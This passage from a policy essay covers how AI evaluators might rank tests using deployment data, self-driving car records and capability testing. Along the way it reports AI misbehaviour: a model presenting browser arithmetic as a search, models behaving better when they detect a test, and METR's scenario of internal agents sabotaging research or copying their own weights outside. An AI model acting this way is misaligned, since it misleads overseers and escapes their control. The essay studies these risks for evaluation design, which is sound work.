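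A much simpler method, assuming that nothing would change, was harder to beat. For GPT-5.4, the simulation's predictions were closer than this method's for 11 of the 20 kinds of misbehavior, but no better overall. They were closer in 8 of the 11 cases where rates changed substantially. Evaluators most need a warning about large changes, but they cannot know in advance which behaviors will change, so they would still have to treat each predicted change with caution.

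The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser to do arithmetic while presenting this as a search. The simulation predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 answers, but the actual rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. Williams and colleagues attribute most of the large errors to differences between their test setup and the real product. They estimate that with a perfect copy of the product, the largest remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold, so better engineering could fix much of the problem.

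Recorded conversations also make it harder for a model to notice that it is being tested. A model that notices might behave better than usual. When the researchers had GPT-5.2 sort conversations into tests and real use, it labeled 5.4 percent of real conversations and 5.1 percent of simulated ones as tests. It labeled at least 98.9 percent of conventional evaluations as tests.

Agents are harder to simulate because their work depends on files and websites that change. Letting an unreleased agent act on live systems could cause the harm the test is meant to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had another model imitate the responses of the agent's tools, using about 120,000 records of OpenAI employees' work with the company's coding agent. They used a third model to distinguish the simulated work from the real work. At first, it misclassified the simulation as real only 11.6 percent of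 the time. After the imitating model got access to the original code and earlier tool responses, that rate rose to 49.5 percent, about what guessing would produce.

### What recorded use adds to the ranking

These tests can provide failure rates, one of the inputs evaluators otherwise have to guess, but they do not measure harm. For GPT-5.4, the grading model found fabricated facts in 322 of every 100,000 answers and extremist content in fewer than 5. An evaluator still has to decide how serious each kind of failure is, and a fabricated fact may be anything from a wrong film date to a wrong drug dose.

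The rates also apply only to part of OpenAI's traffic. The study excluded business accounts, conversations with attached files, and the service through which other companies' software uses the models. Its main analysis also excluded the coding agent. A hiring tool built on GPT-5.4 would probably use the service for other companies' software, so its evaluator could not assume that the ChatGPT rates apply to the tool. The evaluator could apply the same method to the tool's own records if the deployer kept them and had permission to use them.

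Outsiders without access to private records can use public ones. In *Can public chat data predict real-world AI misalignments?* (2026), Hannah Sheahan and Micah Carroll of OpenAI tried the method with WildChat, a collection of a million conversations that people agreed to share in 2023 and 2024. The predictions were typically within a factor of about three of the actual rates, which is surprisingly good for such old data but not precise enough to rank two tests of similar value. Errors were about 37 times larger for the kinds of misbehavior most relevant to agents than for the others, probably because WildChat consists mostly of short chats.

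Sheahan and Carroll also used WildChat to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of those models also appeared in results from Petri, an Anthropic tool that generates test conversations, and the two methods ranked them almost identically. An OpenAI model judged the answers and may have favored OpenAI's models. Replacing it with another OpenAI model hardly changed the order, but this does not rule out a bias that both judges share.

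A shared institution could get more representative results by sending its own grading instructions to developers. Each developer would run them on its users' private conversations and return only the totals. The messages would stay with the developer, and the same rules would apply to every developer. The institution would need to check that a developer had not left out embarrassing conversations, perhaps by having an auditor inspect how the conversations were sampled on the developer's premises.

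Random samples of this size are of little use for studying rare behavior. OpenAI does not expect its method to measure anything that occurs less than once in 200,000 messages. Williams and colleagues suggest oversampling conversations that are likely to go wrong and then correcting for the oversampling, as in the allocation example. OpenAI has since announced LASER, a tool that combines simple classifiers with reasoning models to find the most informative data for safety evaluations. Such methods can make a rare failure easier to find, provided that something in the recorded conversations can trigger it.

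## What deployment data cannot show, and the case for setting priorities by capability

Automated driving is a good example of the limits of deployment data, because California has collected such data since 2014. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) uses this example to show how people treat monitoring and legal compliance records as if they were comparative tests. The paper examines California's disengagement reports, federal crash reports, and a study by Waymo, which runs a driverless taxi service.

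### Three records of self-driving cars

A disengagement occurs when the safety driver in a test car takes over because of a technical failure or another concern. Companies that test on California's public roads have had to report these events every year. The reports leave out simulations, tests in other states and services running under a deployment permit. The California DMV's *Autonomous Vehicle Permit Holders in California* (2026) describes the reports as "not designed for comparative analysis across companies".

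Since 2021 the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration has required companies to report crashes, but not how many miles their vehicles drive. The agency points out that one company could therefore report more crashes than another simply because it runs more vehicles over more miles.

*Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Data to Human Benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2023) reports miles driven as well as crashes. It covers 7.14 million miles that Waymo's cars drove without a human driver in Phoenix, San Francisco and Los Angeles. The cars had 0.6 crashes with a reported injury per million miles, 80 percent lower than the rate of 2.80 for human drivers in similar conditions. Crashes reported to the police were 55 percent less common. Lin and colleagues consider this stronger comparative evidence than the other two sources, but it applies only to conditions like those in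 the study, which excluded freeways, heavy rain and thick fog.

### Four mismatches between a record and a claim

Deployment data may record the wrong event. A cautious safety driver who takes over early causes more disengagements than a careless one, even if their cars drive equally well. Companies also reported many routine handovers that had nothing to do with safety, and the California DMV's *Statement of Reasons for the Modified Regulatory Text* gives this as a reason to replace disengagement reports. California has since adopted broader rules. The DMV's proposals for those rules included reports of hard braking, stranded vehicles and miles driven in both testing and deployment.

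A count of failures also means little without the number of chances to fail. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), an insurer-funded research organization, reviewed 736 crashes of self-driving cars from 2021 to 2024. IIHS's *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) reports that only 22 percent were serious enough that a person would probably have called the police. Waymo had 89 of these crashes, Cruise 50 and Zoox 10. These counts don't show which company's cars crash most often per mile, because only Waymo volunteers its mileage. Cruise's 50 crashes would amount to ten per million miles if its cars had driven 5 million miles, but only one per million if they had driven 50 million.

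The setting affects the rate too. Kusano and colleagues estimate that human drivers have 5.82 injury crashes per million miles in San Francisco and 1.81 in Phoenix. A company that drove only in Phoenix could have a lower rate than one that drove only in San Francisco, even if its cars were less safe.

The fourth mismatch comes from who records the events. Sensors on a driverless car detect almost every scrape, while people do not tell the police about roughly 60 percent of crashes that damage only property. Estimates of human drivers' total crash rate in San Francisco range from about 10 per million miles, based on adjusted police records, to 65, based on a ride-hailing fleet fitted with recording equipment. Whether Waymo's cars have fewer minor crashes than people depends heavily on which figure is right. Kusano and colleagues call their own result on this inconclusive.

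Control over the records is another difficulty. Waymo employees could write the 2023 study because they had the company's mileage data. Lin and colleagues describe a tension between access and independence, since the organization that knows most about a system often has the most to gain from a good result. IIHS later found 68 percent fewer police-reportable crashes over about 50 million driverless miles. This makes it harder to attribute Waymo's result to the company's own choices, although IIHS also had to rely on Waymo's mileage data.

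These mismatches matter less when an evaluator is only choosing what to test. Fifty crashes were enough reason to examine Cruise's cars, regardless of how many miles they had driven. A low incident count is more dangerous, because it may lead an evaluator to skip a system that has few users or that nobody monitors closely.

### The evaluation contract

Lin and colleagues propose that anyone who uses operational data to compare systems first write an "evaluation contract", which states the claim and the assumptions that connect the data to it. The table applies their requirements to an invented claim that hiring tool A wrongly rejects fewer qualified applicants than tool B.

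| What the contract must specify | Entry for the hiring tools |
|---|---|
| The capability, and an outcome that represents it | The share of qualified applicants whom the tool rejects, as judged by recruiters who do not see its scores; not the number of complaints |
| Exposure | All qualified applicants each tool scored during the year |
| Setting | Office jobs in the United States, with the current version of each tool |
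| How the data arise | Both vendors keep every application, and recruiters review a random sample from each |
| Access and independence | An outsider draws the samples, and a second team can repeat the analysis |

An evaluator who starts from the available data may look for a claim that fits the data, such as a comparison of complaints. If the evaluator starts from the claim instead, they will notice that vendors must keep rejected applications from the first day of use, because nobody can reconstruct the sample after a vendor deletes it. Lin and colleagues therefore want developers and regulators to plan for evaluation before deployment.

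The contract is still a concept that Lin and colleagues have not tried on a real comparison, and they leave open how well it would carry over from driving to other fields. Using it would take more work than most decisions about priorities need. It is most useful when a company wants to present a low incident count as evidence that its system is safer than a rival's.

### Harms too rare to observe

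Even complete and comparable records contain little information about very rare harms. By the formula used earlier, a system with a failure rate of p has a (1 − p)ⁿ chance of getting through n independent trials without a failure. Setting this to 5 percent gives the highest rate that is still plausible at 95 percent confidence. Because −ln 0.05 is almost exactly 3, the result for small p is

p ≈ 3/n

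In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars. American roads had 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. To show with 95 percent confidence that their death rate was no higher, driverless cars would need to drive 3/(1.09 × 10⁻⁸), or about 275 million, miles without a death. Google's test fleet had 55 vehicles at the time. A fleet of 100, driving day and night at 25 miles per hour, would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

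That is the best case. To estimate the death rate to within 20 percent, researchers would need to observe about 96 deaths, or (1.96/0.2)². If the cars were as safe as human drivers, this would take 8.8 billion miles, or about 400 years for the same fleet. Injuries are much easier to study because there are about 77 reported injuries per 100 million miles. Waymo's 7.14 million miles were therefore enough to compare injuries but far too few to compare deaths.

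Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver by June 2026. Waymo reports 95 percent fewer crashes with a serious injury or death than the human benchmark, or about three crashes where human drivers would have had about 58. It does not analyze deaths separately because it has too few miles. Showing that its cars match the national death rate would take 275 million miles with no deaths, or about 435 million with one. The national rate is an imperfect standard for Waymo because it includes freeways and motorcycles.

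Waymo accumulated most of these miles by carrying the public, so the evidence came after the decision to deploy. The evidence also combines miles from different versions of the software, because separating them would weaken the statistics. An evaluator who wanted equally strong evidence for only the latest version would have to start again after every update.

A popular chatbot collects trials much faster. Suppose an evaluator wants to show that at most one conversation in 10 million gives someone real help with a weapon. About 30 million harmless conversations would be enough, and a service with 100 million conversations a day would have them within hours. But someone would need to recognize any dangerous conversation, and the formula assumes that people keep using the chatbot in the same way. Once an attacker finds a trick that works every time and shares it, the old failure rate no longer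 applies.

### The case for starting from capability

A new model has no record of use. Kusano and colleagues acknowledge that studies of past crashes cannot establish safety before deployment, and usage logs and incident reports have the same limit. If evaluators wait for such data, the public will be exposed to the model's risks before evaluators have assessed them. Evaluators can instead start testing the model's capabilities as soon as it exists.

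A model's most dangerous use may also come before its release. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* describes three ways this could happen: a thief could steal the model, an employee could misuse it, or an AI agent working inside the company could pursue goals that nobody intended, such as by sabotaging research or copying its own weights to outside computers. Theft is a danger even if nobody is using the model. METR compares this with dangerous pathogens and nuclear technology, where the law requires strong security long before anyone deploys a product.

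METR accepts that testing before public release is probably necessary, but thinks it comes too late for these dangers. It wants developers to test for dangerous capabilities at least before widespread internal use, and to forecast a model's abilities before training it. Deployment disclosure helps little here, because the registers and usage studies described earlier do not cover a developer's own use of an unreleased model. Developers could report that use to an evaluator in confidence, including how many agents are running and which systems they can reach. Confidentiality would matter because, as METR notes, keeping a model secret gives it some protection.

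Misuse after release is also hard to see. Someone planning a cyberattack has good reason to divide the work into innocent-looking questions, spread them over several accounts, or run a downloaded model on their own computer. A ranking by recorded use would understate this activity or omit it.

Some harms are also too large for society to wait and learn from the first case. If a model helped someone release a deadly pathogen, the first report in an incident database would describe the disaster. A capability test can reveal the danger before anyone is hurt, although it will sometimes raise concern about an ability that nobody would have misused.

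UK AISI followed this reasoning in its first year. It chose models it expected to match or surpass the best existing ones in general ability, and suggested that the computing power used in training could help identify them. It then chose the risks with the greatest potential for harm, preferring those where a government has special expertise and would not duplicate others' work. It therefore focused on chemical, biological and cyber misuse, agents acting without oversight, the strength of safeguards, and effects on society such as manipulation.

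The rule is easy to apply because it needs no information about users, but UK AISI acknowledged that the rule could miss dangerous systems. A weaker model might have unusual skill in one field, for example, or become dangerous when a company connects it to new tools. The institute suggested testing again after changes like these, which is possible only if someone reports them, so even capability-led testing needs some deployment disclosure.

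### The objection to a catastrophic-risk focus

American lawmakers who want compulsory testing have mostly made the same choice as UK AISI. Kalkar and colleagues list eight US laws and bills on independent evaluation. Three of them, the Illinois law and the two main federal proposals, would require evaluations or audits of developers, and all three focus on catastrophic risk. Connecticut's voluntary pilot leaves room for more ordinary harms. A reasonable explanation is that a legislature can more easily justify forcing a few wealthy developers to prevent mass deaths than forcing thousands of employers to test their software.

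Kalkar and colleagues object that this focus leaves common harms untested. They cite a draft bill from Anthropic that would have the government act only on an imminent risk of catastrophe from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or loss of control. The risk would have to be of a catastrophe that could kill at least 50 people or cause $1 billion in damage. Most known harms from AI, even when numerous, fall far below this threshold. For example, the hypothetical hiring tool described earlier wrongly rejects thousands of applicants a year but doesn't come near the threshold.

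Road deaths show how much such a threshold can exclude. NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department Announces Record-Low Traffic Deaths & Fatality Rates in 2025* estimates that 36,640 people died on American roads that year. Nearly all of them died in crashes that killed one or a few people, so a safety agency that counted only events with at least 50 deaths would miss almost all of these deaths.

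The objection is also about whom evaluations serve. In a survey that Kalkar and colleagues cite, 91 percent of North American respondents said their organizations used AI for at least one business function. These organizations need to know whether a product works for their staff and customers, which they can't learn from a test of whether the underlying model can help build a weapon. If public money trains evaluators mainly to test for dangerous capabilities, few people may be able to test whether products work for the people who use them. Kalkar and colleagues want evaluators to cover reliability, accessibility, effects on work, and how benefits and burdens fall on different groups.

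They also argue that the focus on catastrophe lets developers define the agenda. Anthropic's draft gives this some support, because a high threshold for government action leaves the company free in most other cases. But this does not show that developers invented the concern or always benefit from it. UK AISI, a government body, explains its choice by the size of the possible harm, and METR's proposal to test before internal use would slow developers down when they face the least outside scrutiny. The argument is more convincing as a criticism of the high threshold than of the focus on catastrophe.

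### What the two sides dispute

Both sides think severity matters. Kalkar and colleagues list severe and irreversible harm among their criteria for independent evaluation, and UK AISI studies AI's effects on society as well as weapons. They differ mainly over how much weight to give a catastrophe that has not happened, and past records can do little to settle this. By the reasoning used for driverless cars, ten years without a catastrophe would show with 95 percent confidence only that the annual chance of one is below about 26 percent (1 − 0.05^(1/10)).

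This makes the value-of-information ranking unstable for such events. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1 trillion, and experts put its annual chance anywhere between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 100. The expected harm is between $10 million and $10 billion a year. At the higher figure, tests for catastrophe could take the institution's whole budget, while at the lower one they might rank below tests of hiring tools.

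People also disagree about who would find a harm if this institution did not look for it. Customers, journalists, courts and regulators can discover that a chatbot handles refunds badly, but few of them could discover that an unreleased model can design a pathogen. This favors spending scarce public money on testing for dangerous capabilities. The argument is weaker when victims never learn of the harm, as when a job application is wrongly rejected, or cannot afford to complain or sue.

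The two kinds of testing compete more for money and political attention than for staff. A test of cyber abilities needs security specialists and a protected computer network, while a test of a medical summary tool needs doctors and hospital records, so an institution that canceled one could not simply move its experts to the other.

### A budget that serves both

When experts disagree this much, an institution can give each approach a fixed share of its money. Neither side would get what it considers ideal, but a mistake about the probability of catastrophe would no longer eliminate half of the program. The shares below are invented, and they also borrow from the mix of cases that Kalkar and colleagues suggest for rechecking evaluators' work.

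| Share of budget | How the institution chooses what to test | What the share is for |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | Models likely to match or surpass the best in a dangerous ability, before wide internal use | Severe harms with no record of use |
| 40% | The ranking by deployment information | Known and common harms |
| 10% | A random draw from all registered uses | Harms that both rules overlook |
| 10% | Credible complaints and incident reports | Problems that appear during the year |

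The random tests check the ranking. If they uncover serious faults as often as the tests from the ranked list, the ranking adds little and the institution should revise its estimates. A small random sample leaves much uncertainty, however. If 20 randomly chosen uses all pass a test that never misses a fault, as many as 14 percent of registered uses could still have a serious fault, at 95 percent confidence (1 − 0.05^(1/20)).

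The institution could check its capability tests by giving testers a model with a known dangerous ability, without telling them what the ability is, and seeing whether they detect it. It should not judge the tests by how many dangers they find, because a year without a finding could mean that the models were harmless or that the tests were poor.

The two main shares would also support each other. If a capability test shows that a new model is good at finding software flaws, the institution can look for deployments that give the model access to important networks and move those deployments up the ranked list. Records of how people use models can also inform capability tests. UK AISI suggests that when the feared attacker is a novice, evaluators could take prompts from recorded conversations with inexperienced users. The test would then measure what a novice could get from the model, which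 may be far less than an expert could.

A drawback of fixed shares is that if one important test needs more than its share allows, the institution may have to spend the money on several less useful ones. This is especially likely at small institutions, because 40 percent of a small budget may not pay for a single serious study of biological risks. A small institution could specialize in one kind of test and arrange for another institution to cover the rest, provided that both publish what they have left out.

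### Who should set the shares

Test results cannot determine how to divide the budget, because that depends on how much a society cares about a small chance of disaster compared with frequent smaller harms. This is a good reason to leave the decision, like the choice of criteria for independent evaluation, to legislators, whom voters can remove.

But legislators are slow, and companies lobby them. A percentage written into law could be wrong within a year if a new model has unexpected abilities. It might be better for the law to set a minimum for each share, perhaps 25 percent for capability and 25 percent for recorded use, and let the institution allocate the rest each year and publish its reasons. The minimums would also make it harder for an administration to drop a whole category of tests without a vote.

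Evaluators should choose the individual tests because they know which questions their methods can answer and may have secret information about threats. If they also decided what share of the effort each risk receives, they might favor risks that are easy to measure, or neglect the same risks as the people they know who work for developers.

Developers need a different role, because only they know what their unreleased models can do and how their own staff use them. They could be required to report this to the institution and allowed to comment when a planned test would not work. Kalkar and colleagues would let companies give similar technical advice on requests for proposals but not vote on who gets the work. It makes sense to deny developers a vote on the budget too, since each would benefit from moving money away from tests of its own weak points.

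People affected by AI often know about harms that do not appear in any official record. Disabled applicants, for example, may notice long before the vendor does that a video interview tool keeps cutting them off. Yet in Kalkar and colleagues' table of roles, communities and the public receive summaries and public statements but have no part in setting requirements. Institutes that help with joint tests but have no authority over their design are in a similar position.

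A panel of affected people could control the 10 percent reserved for complaints, with evaluators advising on which tests are feasible. The panel would need paid members and technical help, and the institution would have to decide which groups to include. It should not control the capability share, because its members would struggle to judge the danger of an unreleased model they cannot see. But it could make the institution test a harm that legislators, evaluators and developers had all considered too small to prioritize.
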